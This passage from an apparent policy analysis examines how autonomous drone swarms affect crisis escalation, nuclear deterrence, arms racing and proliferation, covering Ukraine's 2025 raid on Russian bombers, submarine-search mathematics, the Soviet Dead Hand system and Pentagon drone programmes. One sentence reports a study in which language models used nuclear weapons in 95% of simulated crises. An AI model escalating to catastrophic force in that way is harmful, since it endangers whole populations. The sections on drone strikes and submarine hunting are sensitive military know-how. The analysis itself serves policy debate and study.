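Horowitz gives the main reasons to doubt that automated forces would turn a crisis into a war. Armed forces want weapons that work, which rules out weapons that start fights without orders. Leaders who want to keep their freedom to act also have little reason to let a machine decide whether to escalate. Fast software might even give them more time to think by detecting an attack earlier.

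These arguments are strongest for nuclear weapons, which are Horowitz's main subject. A commander has much less to lose from a cheap drone's mistake, and so less reason to insist on control. Even an army that values control may choose a largely automatic system, such as the Patriot, when it expects attacks too fast for people to handle. Horowitz seems more worried about conventional weapons. NTI's *Risky Business* quotes him as saying that their autonomy may pose a "large risk" to stability in a crisis, partly because a country that fights at machine speed can lose just as quickly. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) also warn in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that this speed, together with automation bias, could lead to unintended escalation.

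A better reason for optimism is that people would still have to send troops, aircraft and missiles to turn a clash between swarms into a war. If the only losses are drones, leaders can treat the clash as an expensive accident, and the American players in Lin-Greenberg's war games reacted mildly when they lost an uncrewed aircraft. War could therefore be far less likely than a false trigger. If 1 false trigger in 50 led to war, the 10% chance of a false trigger in the table would mean about a 0.2% chance of war.

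Nobody knows whether 1 in 50 is realistic. Altmann and Sauer's examples of runaway software come from bookselling and finance. No army is known to have used a large autonomous swarm in combat, so the lack of a military example is weak evidence that the danger is small.

Leaders' fear of an attack is probably the most likely reason an accident would lead to war. Suppose that before the clash, each government thought there was a 20% chance that the other was about to attack, below the 30% threshold in the earlier example. Then the swarms fight. Each side may have records showing that the other fired first, and each has lost drones it needed for its defence. If both governments now put the chance of an attack at 50%, striking first looks better to both of them, even though neither wanted the clash. A hotline or agreed rules for encounters could help by letting one side explain that its software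 had made a mistake, but the other side might not believe it, because a government planning a surprise attack would say the same thing.

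## The threat to nuclear forces

A nuclear power can wait in a crisis if it is confident that enough of its weapons would survive an attack. Conventional drones could weaken that confidence by threatening its bombers, missile launchers and submarines, or the radars and command posts that serve them. As *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out, an attacker could do this without being the first to use a nuclear weapon. Ukraine has already destroyed nuclear-capable bombers with small drones. Submarines are much harder to reach than bombers, and they matter more for retaliation.

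### Ukraine's raid on the bomber bases

On 1 June 2025, 117 small first-person-view drones flew out of wooden cabins on trucks parked near Russian air bases, including one in Siberia and one in the Arctic. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, had spent a year and a half preparing the attack, which it called Operation Spiderweb. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) lists five target bases. The strike on one, Ukrainka, failed because the explosives went off on the way there.

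Ukraine first said it had hit 41 aircraft, and one of its officials later said it had destroyed at least 13. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, puts the likely toll at 12: seven Tu-95MS heavy bombers, four Tu-22M3 medium-range bombers and an An-12 transport plane. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed 10 or 11, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed*. Janes counted at least 22, including heavily damaged aircraft. Some of the aircraft hit may already have been out of use. TWZ's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* (2025) notes that at least one of the two A-50 radar planes in Ukraine's video was missing engines.

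Software played a smaller part than some early accounts suggested. CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* reported that the drones "independently located and struck targets". The SBU described a mix of AI and manual control, with some drones continuing along a planned route to a designated target after they lost their signal. *Walking Into Spiderwebs* (Weaver, 2025) found that the published footage looked like human piloting. The drones flew at about 10 metres a second, although drones of that type can reach 40, and one landed on a bomber's wing, which is how a pilot coping with delayed video would fly. CEPA, a Washington research institute, found no direct evidence that AI guided the final approach.

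The raid therefore mostly shows what human pilots can do with surprise and good planning. Weaver expects a fully autonomous version to be harder to stop. The drones could start from farther away and all launch at once, overwhelming the guards. Russia also could not stop them by shutting down the mobile phone network, which probably carried the pilots' signals in 2025. Weaver concludes that only automatic defences could react in the seconds between spotting such a swarm and being hit. A base that installed them would have weapons prone to false alarms next to its nuclear bombers.

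### What the raid did to Russia's deterrent

The raid did little damage to Russia's ability to retaliate. CSIS counts about 65 bombers in Russia's strategic nuclear force, so the seven Tu-95s destroyed were about 11% of them. The Tu-22M3 doesn't count as a strategic bomber because its range is too short. Bombers carry only 586 of Russia's estimated 2,832 strategic warheads, and missiles on land and in submarines carry the rest. If each bomber carries an equal share, the seven that Ukraine destroyed would have carried about 2% of Russia's strategic warheads.

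The loss mattered more for the war in Ukraine. Several of the bombers were already loaded with conventional cruise missiles, and Russia no longer makes either model. Its bomber upgrade programme also faces significant delays, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

Russia's doctrine permits using nuclear weapons if an attack on important military sites would disrupt its nuclear response. CSIS judged that the raid met this condition, but saw no public sign that Russia had changed its nuclear posture. Russian officials were slow to comment. President Putin told President Trump that he would respond, and Russia then launched record numbers of conventional drones and missiles at Ukraine, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why U.S. should be worried about Ukrainian attack on Russian warplanes* (2025).

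Analysts disagree about what the raid means for stability. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concluded that such attacks within a local conventional war will not provoke a nuclear response, because Russia's nuclear doctrine is aimed at the United States. Stanford FSI's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* emphasizes that Russia's threat failed. Moscow had long insisted that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could bring nuclear retaliation, but Ukraine attacked them anyway. Massa, a nuclear strategy specialist at the Atlantic Council, considers the raid less novel and places it in a long history of attacks on airfields from behind enemy lines. During the Second World War, for example, British raiders destroyed hundreds of aircraft on the ground in North Africa.

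A nuclear power might react less calmly than Russia did to Ukraine's drone raid on its bombers if the attacker also had nuclear weapons. Ukraine has none, so Russia had no reason to fear that the raid was the start of a nuclear attack. If American drones destroyed Russian bombers, or Chinese drones destroyed American ones, the victim would have to consider that possibility within minutes. Russia has also reacted more strongly when it blamed the West. After Ukraine struck targets in Russia with Western missiles in November 2024, Russia fired a nuclear-capable missile at Ukraine.

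The United States has begun to worry about its own bombers. DroneXL (2026) reports that in August 2026 an official at US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, called the raid "utterly eye-opening". Moving the command's roughly 140 bombers between bases or building shelters for them would make a similar raid much harder. Small drones could hardly damage its roughly 400 land-based missiles, because each is in an underground silo built to survive a nearby nuclear explosion and an FPV drone carries only a few kilograms of explosive.

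### Mobile launchers, radars and command posts

Russia and China also keep missiles on trucks that can hide in forests or mountains. *AI and ISR* explains that this appeals to them because hiding a weapon has always been cheaper than hardening it with a concrete shelter. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that better sensors are making hiding less effective.

Autonomy would threaten mobile launchers mainly by allowing weapons to search for a launcher that has moved since it was found. If a launcher drives away at 40 kilometres an hour after a satellite spots it, half an hour later it could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. A missile aimed at the old position would probably miss, but drones that select their own targets could search the area when they arrived.

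Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, argues that AI can already combine data from satellites, hacked phones and drones to track and destroy targets that survive by moving. His main example is a car insurer that tracks customers through a phone app they agreed to install, whereas missile crews practise hiding. In 1991, American-led aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks without a confirmed kill. Sensors are much better now, but an attacker would also have to get its drones past air defences and deep into Russia or China, and reach dozens of launchers at about the same time.

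Early-warning radars are easier targets because they are large, fragile and unable to move. Ukraine struck Russian early-warning radars in May 2024. Russia's deputy foreign minister warned that the response could be "asymmetrical" and accused the United States of underestimating how serious it might be. A state might attack a radar for conventional reasons, such as helping its drones get through, but the victim would still lose some of its ability to detect incoming nuclear missiles, which is also what an enemy planning a nuclear strike would want.

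Attacks on command posts are ambiguous in the same way. Kimball warns in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Association, 2026) that autonomous weapons could hit nuclear infrastructure and prompt nuclear retaliation, and writes that India launched such an attack in its 2025 war with Pakistan. It is unclear how autonomous India's weapons were, and an Indian air marshal denied that India had hit the Kirana Hills, a suspected nuclear storage site. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons.

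### Searching the ocean for submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear force to find. A formula that the mathematician Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy during the Second World War gives a rough idea of how much a large number of underwater drones would help:

P = 1 − exp(−Nvwt/A)

P is the chance that at least one drone detects a particular submarine. N is the number of drones, v is their speed, w is the width of the strip in which each can detect a submarine, t is the duration of the search and A is the search area. The formula assumes that the drones search at random.

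A drone that travels at 10 kilometres an hour and detects submarines in a strip 2 kilometres wide sweeps 480 square kilometres in 24 hours. A thousand of them sweep 480,000 square kilometres, or 48% of a million-square-kilometre area about the size of Egypt. Some of their paths overlap, so the chance of detecting a submarine in that area is about 38%.

| Drones | Chance of detecting the submarine in a day |
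|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 38% |
| 5,000 | 91% |

Some strategists worry about autonomy at sea because it would let a navy search for nuclear-armed submarines with thousands of cheap underwater drones, far more than people could steer by hand. A search on that scale would have a good chance of succeeding, while one with ten expensive vessels would almost certainly fail.

The result depends heavily on the assumed detection width. If each drone can detect a quiet submarine only within a strip 200 metres wide, the chance that 1,000 drones would find it falls from 38% to about 5%. The size of the area matters just as much. In 20,000 square kilometres of sea outside a naval port, 100 drones would have about a 91% chance of finding it, but the submarine's own navy would be patrolling there and could hunt the drones.

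The formula also leaves out several things that mostly help the submarine:

- **Evasion.** A submarine can travel several times faster than these drones, although it makes more noise when it does. If the drones search by sending out pulses of sound, its crew may hear them first and leave.
- **Communication.** Radio waves hardly penetrate seawater. A drone that finds a submarine has to surface to report it, or send a slow acoustic message that may not travel far. If the submarine moves at 10 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere in an area of about 300 square kilometres an hour later.
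- **Endurance.** A small drone may run out of power before it reaches the patrol area, so ships would have to deliver and replace thousands of them. Underwater gliders can stay at sea for months, but they travel at only about 1 kilometre an hour, so a search would need ten times as many.

False alarms would also hinder the attacker, because whales, wrecks and other vessels can look like a submarine to a simple sensor. The attacker would have to check each report before the real submarine moved away.

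### From finding to disarming

A disarming strike has to destroy every submarine at sea, because a single survivor can still devastate the attacker's cities. Suppose a country has ten submarines on patrol and its enemy has a 90% chance of finding and sinking each one. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%, and on average one submarine survives. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the enemy would need about a 99% chance of finding and sinking each one.

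This calculation assumes that each success or failure is independent of the others. If the drones all run the same software, they might find every submarine or miss every one. In the extreme case, the chance of a complete success would rise to 90%. But the attacker would be betting its survival on a system it had never tested against the whole enemy fleet at once.

Timing makes the task even harder. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains that an attacker must follow all the submarines in real time, destroy them within minutes while also destroying the mobile launchers, and prevent the victim from launching on warning. Because underwater drones are slow, they could destroy the submarines in time only if armed drones were already following every one. If the attacker had a 35% chance of destroying the submarines and a 50% chance of destroying the launchers,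 its chance of destroying both would be about 17%, before accounting for the missiles in silos.

### Fearing a strike that would fail

Even if a first strike against a state's nuclear forces would fail, the state's belief that it might succeed can be dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that the mere impression that an enemy can find a state's nuclear weapons could undermine deterrence. A state that feared this would move closer to hair-trigger alert and be more likely to take ambiguous signs of an attack seriously.

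Suppose an enemy's drones have an independent 5% chance of sinking each of ten submarines. The chance of sinking all ten is then about one in ten trillion. But the submarines' owner can see only how many drones there are, not how good their sensors are. If its military plans for a 90% chance of losing each submarine, it will think there is a 35% chance of losing all ten. Waiting then looks more dangerous, so striking first looks better than waiting even at a lower risk of being attacked.

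A nuclear-armed state might respond to this threat by preparing to launch on warning, or by letting officers fire without an order from the capital. It might also send its mobile launchers into the countryside early in a crisis. Each step protects its ability to retaliate, but the first two make an accidental launch more likely, and the third could look like preparation for an attack.

China may be the most important case. It wants to keep its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* says this policy depends on forces that could survive a full nuclear strike and retaliate. Chinese strategists had debated the danger from drones for years before the raid on Russia's bombers, and the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Imposing Costs in the Indo-Pacific* argues that the raid probably confirmed their fears.

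### Missile defence by drone

Missile defence makes these fears worse because it works best against the few missiles left after a first strike. Suppose a state has 200 warheads and its enemy's defence can stop 80% of whatever arrives. If the state fires first, 40 warheads get through. If the enemy strikes first and destroys 180 of the state's warheads, the state can fire only 20, and 4 get through. In practice the gap would probably be wider, since 200 warheads might overwhelm a defence that could handle 20.

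Interceptor drones like Ukraine's could not stop a long-range missile's warhead, which falls at several kilometres a second. Drones could be more useful in the first few minutes after launch, when the missile is still climbing and its engines are easy to see. In 2017, the physicists Richard Garwin and Theodore Postol proposed keeping drones armed with fast interceptor missiles on patrol near North Korea to shoot down missiles at this stage. Because the engines burn for only three to five minutes, operators would be strongly tempted to let the drones fire on their own. A drone that mistook a rocket carrying a satellite for a nuclear missile could start a crisis.

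This kind of defence would threaten small countries far more than large ones. Drones off the coast of North Korea could cover most of its launch sites. Russia and China can launch from deep inland, where enemy drones would not survive for long, and from submarines in distant seas. But a state may respond to a defence long before it works. American defences cannot stop a large Russian attack, yet Schwartz and Horowitz list several weapons that Russia is developing to get around missile defences, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone.

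### Automatic retaliation

A state that fears losing its leaders or communications in a first strike could automate part of its response. The Soviet Union did this with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once switched on by a person, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it gave officers in a bunker the authority to launch. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019), three officers would then have fired small command rockets to fly across the country and trigger the remaining missiles. Some reports suggest that Russia still has the system.

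In 2019 the American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin called for a US version of the Soviet "Dead Hand" system for automated nuclear retaliation, arguing that faster and stealthier weapons leave leaders too little time to respond. Such a system could in theory calm a crisis, because leaders who are sure of retaliation have less need to launch on an uncertain warning.

Conventional drones strengthen the case for a system like Dead Hand but also make it more dangerous. If drones can destroy command posts, a state has more reason to want a way to retaliate that does not depend on those posts. But losing contact with the leadership was one of the two signs Dead Hand was built to detect, and a conventional attack could now produce it. Only the explosion sensors and the officers in the bunker could then prevent a mistaken launch.

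Schwartz and Horowitz argued in August 2026 that a state could also use automation for aggression. Dead Hand was meant to guarantee retaliation for a nuclear attack. A future Russian government might instead invade Estonia or Poland and announce that computers would launch a nuclear weapon if NATO intervened, hoping that NATO would take an automated threat more seriously.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes three survey experiments with British politicians and members of the public. Participants first saw a vague warning from President Putin to NATO about defending Estonia, then an explicit nuclear threat in which either people or an AI system controlled the launch.

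| Experiment | Who saw which threat | Expected chance of nuclear use, if automated | Support for defying Russia, if automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Each saw one version | 12.3 points higher | Lower |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Each saw one version, in milder wording | Higher | No clear difference |
| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | Each saw both versions | No clear difference | About 9 points lower |

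The results from the public are fairly consistent on whether people believed the threat, but less so on whether it worked. In the first experiment, 20% strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the non-automated one, but between 42 and 47% supported using missiles or aircraft to defend Estonia. The second experiment dropped a sentence stressing that a computer would make the final decision, and the difference in support was no longer statistically significant.

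The nine-point gap among the members of parliament is more reliable than it would be if half of them had seen each version, because the same people answered both. In *Delegating Destruction*, the published version of the study, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) calculate that a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Its cause is less clear. The politicians put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3% after the vague warning, 38.5% after the explicit threat and 39.1% after the automated one, so nearly all of the increase came from making the threat explicit rather than from automating it. The automated threat changed their opposition by only 0.18 points on a seven-point scale.

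The experiments thus give a government some reason, but not a strong one, to think that automation would help it win a confrontation. The answers about accidents are more worrying. Members of the public thought an accidental launch was about 13 percentage points more likely with the automated system. The politicians saw no clear difference (28% against 26%), perhaps because they assumed a state would test such a system thoroughly. If leaders elsewhere think the same way, fear of an accident may restrain them less than it should.

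### Objections to automated launch

Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automating nuclear launch and describe several ways it could go wrong. Nobody has data from real nuclear wars to train such a system on, and its developers may build their own mistaken assumptions into it. The Soviet Union, for example, used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Officials fed it mostly information that fitted their belief in American aggression, and its output contributed to a nuclear scare during a NATO exercise in 1983.

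Hackers could also interfere with automated retaliation. In war games that Schwartz and Horowitz cite, many players who could exploit a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with that ability chose to launch a nuclear attack. A state that automated its retaliation would therefore give its enemies a new reason to attack its computers, and perhaps to strike first.

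Some supporters of nuclear modernisation agree. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, says the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. Peters would still use AI to help officials understand how a crisis might escalate, but that could create its own problems. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes a study at King's College London in which language models used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. The article argues that fear of AI launching the weapons distracts from more realistic dangers.

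In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (June 2026) report that putting AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continues, such as using AI to protect nuclear command networks from hackers, but the department is concentrating its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. They also see modest progress among nuclear powers towards agreeing on human control of nuclear weapons.

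This makes an American version of Dead Hand look unlikely for now, but AI could still affect a decision to launch. Scharre and Depp note that the Pentagon used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in its recent operations in Iran. A president could one day receive a warning from similar software that an enemy's drones are following American submarines. The president would still make the decision, but might have only minutes to judge whether the warning was right. Scharre and Depp warned in a 2024 article for War on the Rocks that keeping humans in the loop would not be enough.

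## Arms racing and the spread of autonomous weapons

A state that fears a rival's swarms can build its own, which gives the rival the same fear. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which what one state does to protect itself makes another less safe, even if neither wants a war. For example, drones that Taiwan buys to sink an invasion fleet could also attack Chinese ships in port.

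Autonomy worsens the dilemma because it is mostly software. A satellite photograph can show how many drones a rival has, but not whether they need an operator's approval to attack, so a cautious government will assume they don't. Altmann and Sauer add that arms races speed up when a new technology seems about to give one side a clear advantage. Each side then hurries to avoid falling behind, and an agreement to ban the technology may come too late.

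### The choice between restraint and deployment

Suppose two rival countries, A and B, each decide whether to deploy autonomous weapons or hold back. In the table, the first number is the value of the outcome to A and the second is its value to B. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A deploys | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

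Both countries would rather hold back together than deploy together. But if B holds back, A can get 4 instead of 3 by deploying. If B deploys, A gets 2 by deploying too and nothing by holding back. The same is true for B. Each country therefore does better by deploying, whatever the other does, so they end up with 2 each when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back would not solve it, because each side would gain by breaking the promise.

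Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, described a somewhat different position in March 2016. Altmann and Sauer quote him as saying that the United States would not let machines decide to kill, and would delegate authority only for tasks too fast for people, such as cyber and electronic warfare. But Work also said the United States might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how to compete. If he described American preferences accurately, the United States would hold back as long as its rivals did, and deploying alone would be worth less than 3 to it.

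### When a weapon is a burden to its owner

Deploying autonomous weapons unilaterally may be unattractive because the owner cannot trust them not to shoot at friendly troops or start a fight that nobody ordered. Altmann and Sauer point out that friendly fire at machine speed gives armed forces a reason to keep people in the decision chain.

The game changes if owning an unreliable weapon lowers each side's payoff from deploying by b. Holding back is still worth 3 if the rival holds back and 0 if the rival deploys.

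| Burden (b) | Value of deploying alone | Value if both deploy | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | Deploy, whatever the rival does |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | Do what the rival does |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

With a burden of 1.5, holding back is better only if the chance that the rival will do the same is above 50%. Reassurance can work in this case, because neither side wants to cheat if it expects the other to comply. With a burden of 3, holding back is better even if the rival does not, because a country has no reason to copy weapons that often hit the wrong side.

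Unreliability is a bigger burden for some weapons than for others. Patriot batteries killed three friendly airmen in 2003, but the US Army kept the system because it needed something fast enough to stop missiles. A cheap drone can do its owner little harm if it lands where there are only enemy soldiers. The burden also shrinks as software improves, so states that hold back because they distrust the machines may not do so for long. And leaders who fear falling behind may skip the tests that would show how unreliable a weapon is.

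### What the United States has ordered and received

The Pentagon launched its Replicator programme in August 2023 to counter China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), the department asked to move $300 million from other uses in fiscal 2023, secured $200 million for 2024 and requested $500 million for 2025. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the exact number of systems it delivered is classified, and that supporters say the programme changed how the Pentagon buys weapons.

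Its successor, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. For 2027 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). But $53.6 billion of that depended on Congress passing a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority.

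Congress does not seem likely to provide it. None of its defence spending bills counted the reconciliation money, according to Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (2026). After the Democrats won the midterm elections, McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, judged that a reconciliation bill was probably no longer an option. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion package was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). The House Appropriations Committee gave the group $1 billion, while the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists an additional $3 billion. Even $1 billion would be more than four times the group's 2026 budget.

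Part of the full $53.6 billion request was for things other than weapons. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, reports that it included $16.9 billion for buying uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion for defences against them and $13.5 billion for moving supplies under attack. Only $4.5 billion was for "collaborative autonomy", which lets machines work together.

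The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, raised the possibility of giving up some expensive weapons to buy cheap autonomous ones, as Freedberg (2026) reports in *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*.

Deliveries have been slower than planned:

| Programme | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Thousands of systems by August 2025 | Hundreds |
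| Drone Dominance, first round | 22,320 drones in 4.5 months | 13,440 after more than five months |
| Drone Dominance, all rounds | More than 200,000 drones by 2027 | About 60,000 more planned after the second round |
| Deliveries to the Middle East, 2026 | None published | More than 1,300 attack drones and 24,000 counter-drone systems |

Drone Dominance is a series of contests in which military operators test companies' attack drones and the Pentagon orders from the winners. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reports the first-round figures from the official tracker on 25 August. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) puts the first order higher, at about 30,000. At five million drones a year, Ukraine builds 13,440 in about a day.

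Official announcements can make the American arsenal sound more autonomous than it is. In November the Pentagon said it had sent over 25,000 "autonomous and counter-drone systems" to the Middle East, but Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) shows that more than 24,000 of them were for stopping drones. The weapons in the first round of Drone Dominance are FPV drones, which normally need a pilot.

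The Pentagon also put its uncrewed programmes under one office in July 2026, and in September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives a target date of 1 October 2027 for the command. Ukraine created a separate branch for uncrewed forces in 2024, and Russia followed in 2025.

### Programmes in other countries

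Russia and Ukraine have gone furthest in using autonomous weapons because each can test a new model on the other within weeks. Both have tried drones that reportedly choose their own targets, although most of their drones still need a person to choose them.

China's programme is harder to judge. China publishes no budget for autonomous weapons, and developers choose what outsiders see of its swarm tests. In September 2025 it paraded uncrewed aircraft, large underwater drones and four-legged robots through Beijing, but outsiders could not assess their software from the parade. Chinese companies have also offered autonomous technology for export. In 2019 Mark Esper, then US defence secretary, said that some were advertising drones that could carry out lethal strikes with full autonomy.

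Israel and Turkey are important mainly as exporters. Israel has exported the Harpy, which can find and attack radars without an operator, and the related Harop, which an operator can steer. The Turkish company STM makes the Kargu-2, a drone that reached Libya.

Governments are clearly competing to build drones, but the evidence that they are giving machines more authority because their rivals did so is weaker. Hegseth justified the new American command mainly by Ukraine's experience. Ukraine wants autonomy because of jamming and a shortage of soldiers, and would want it even if Russia had no autonomous weapons. This makes mutual restraint harder than Work's remark suggests, because a rival's promise not to deploy such weapons would remove only one of the reasons to deploy them.

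### Why autonomous weapons spread more easily than nuclear ones

Altmann and Sauer argue that governments have fewer points at which they could stop autonomous weapons from spreading, because these weapons need no rare ingredients. A nuclear bomb, by contrast, needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. International inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and they can count, seal and weigh it.

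Civilian industry makes most of the parts for autonomous weapons and keeps lowering their prices. Altmann and Sauer give the example of lidar, a laser sensor that self-driving cars use to map their surroundings, whose price had fallen from at least $10,000 to a few hundred dollars by 2017. Russia's Molniya drones use computers from Nvidia's Jetson Orin family, which engineers also use in robots and cameras. The cheapest development kit in that family cost $249 at the end of 2024. The United States bans the sale of these computers to Russia, but they still reach the country.

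Software spreads even more easily. YOLO, a popular family of programs for recognising objects in video, began as academic research that anyone could download. Its creator, Joseph Redmon, gave up computer vision research in 2020, partly because of its military uses. The drones in Ukraine's raid on the Russian bomber bases used ArduPilot, a free autopilot that hobbyists helped to write. A state can refuse to publish its best programs, but every drone that uses them carries a copy into enemy territory. Investigators who recover a drone can read whatever its owner has not encrypted, as they did in Zaporizhzhia.

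Complete weapons spread through sales and copying. Israel sold the Harpy to China in the 1990s, and China later displayed a very similar drone, the ASN-301. Iran supplied Shaheds to Russia in 2022, and Russia soon built its own factory for them. The United States then modelled its LUCAS attack drone on the Shahed and sent the first squadron to the Middle East in late 2025. Seapower's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) describes this deployment. The design passed from Iran, a heavily sanctioned country, to its main enemy in about three years. North Korea's state media reported in March 2025 that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones with AI, though outsiders cannot check how well the drones worked.

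The American delays show that parts shortages can still hold up anyone who wants many drones. US law bars the military from using Chinese components, and Roblin reports shortages of motors, batteries, sensors, chips and navigation systems from other suppliers. Russia and Ukraine each build millions of drones from cheap Chinese parts. China therefore has more influence over the spread of these weapons than any other country, but it earns money from selling the parts, and a group that needs only a few hundred drones could probably buy the parts through middlemen.

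### From a crude weapon to a useful one

Altmann and Sauer distinguish between autonomous weapons that meet a professional army's standards and crude ones that less scrupulous buyers might accept. They think second- or third-tier states, and perhaps armed groups, could build the crude ones with technology already available in 2017. An armed, remotely controlled drone has most of the necessary hardware, so making it autonomous is largely a software problem.

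A crude weapon might fail before its software has to make any decisions. In the first Drone Dominance contest, only 24% of the drones flew 10 kilometres, although professional companies had built them for it. In the second contest, a few months later, all 11 models that the military tested at long distance reached 15 kilometres. Companies with money and a demanding customer can evidently fix such failures quickly, but an armed group would have to test its weapons in secret.

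Recognising military targets takes longer to master because it requires footage of the right vehicles, in the right weather and under the enemy's latest camouflage. Developers can download software that recognises trucks, but not software that reliably distinguishes Russian trucks from Ukrainian ones in the snow. By the end of 2024, a Ukrainian system called OCHI had stored two million hours of video from drones at the front. Few countries have a similar archive.

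The weapon must also navigate without satellite signals and carry an explosive that goes off on impact but not in the hands of the person launching it. Its owner then has to replace lost weapons, and update the software whenever the enemy adapts. An army that skips these steps may get a weapon that fails in its second month of use. Someone planning a single massacre could skip several of them, because the victims would have no time to adapt.

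### What armed groups have done so far

The Islamic State was the first armed group to use small drones on a large scale. In October 2016, two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq were examining one of its drones when an explosive hidden inside killed them. During the battle for Mosul, the group's pilots dropped grenades from modified hobby drones. An American general later recalled that about 70 of the group's drones appeared within 24 hours, with as many as 12 in the air at once.

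Other groups have since hit more important targets. On 7 October 2023, Hamas used small drones to drop explosives on Israel's observation towers and remote-controlled machine guns before its fighters crossed the border from Gaza. In July 2024, a Houthi drone flew from Yemen to Tel Aviv and killed a man. In August 2025, Colombian officials said a rebel faction's drone attack had destroyed a police helicopter and killed at least a dozen officers.

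None of these attacks is known to have involved a weapon that selected its own target. Pilots steered most of the small drones, and long-range ones like the Houthis' typically fly to coordinates entered before launch. The closest to an exception is the Kargu-2, a drone used in Libya by forces that included militias, though no one has proven that it selected its own targets.

Armed groups may have had little use for autonomy. They usually launch a few drones at a time and can find enough pilots to fly them. They can also hit a building or a parked aircraft using only its coordinates, because it doesn't move. Better jamming could make autonomy more useful to them, although pilots could still control drones at short range through fibre-optic cable. A group that wanted hundreds of drones to strike at once would have a stronger reason to let them choose their own targets.

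An armed group might not have to develop the software for autonomous weapons itself. Many consumer drones can already follow a person the user marks on a screen, which is close to what a homing module does. Iran has supplied the Houthis and Hezbollah with drones and parts for years. If it added target-selecting software to the drones it sends, both groups could have autonomous weapons.

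## The international debate over a ban

A treaty could slow the spread of autonomous weapons, and governments have discussed one in Geneva since 2014. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years writing an international instrument, but did not settle whether it would be legally binding. They argue mostly about civilians, responsibility and the law of war, and rarely about crises between nuclear powers. A treaty that satisfies most of its supporters could therefore do little for strategic stability.

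### The arguments for prohibition

The legal argument for a ban rests on two duties in international humanitarian law. An attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Supporters say both duties require human judgement. Software that recognises a rifle may still mistake a farmer for a soldier, as Kallenborn pointed out. The second duty, known as proportionality, is even harder for software to meet, because the value of destroying a particular tank depends on the commander's wider plan. If machines cannot make these judgements, an army that lets them choose targets will break the law.

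Opponents of a ban reply that the law binds people, not machines. A commander can make the judgement in advance, by sending the weapon where there are no civilians or setting it to attack only warships. This works fairly well at sea but badly in a town, where the commander's information about the streets may be out of date before the weapon arrives. The legal argument therefore supports limits on where and how long a weapon may search better than it supports a ban on all autonomous weapons.

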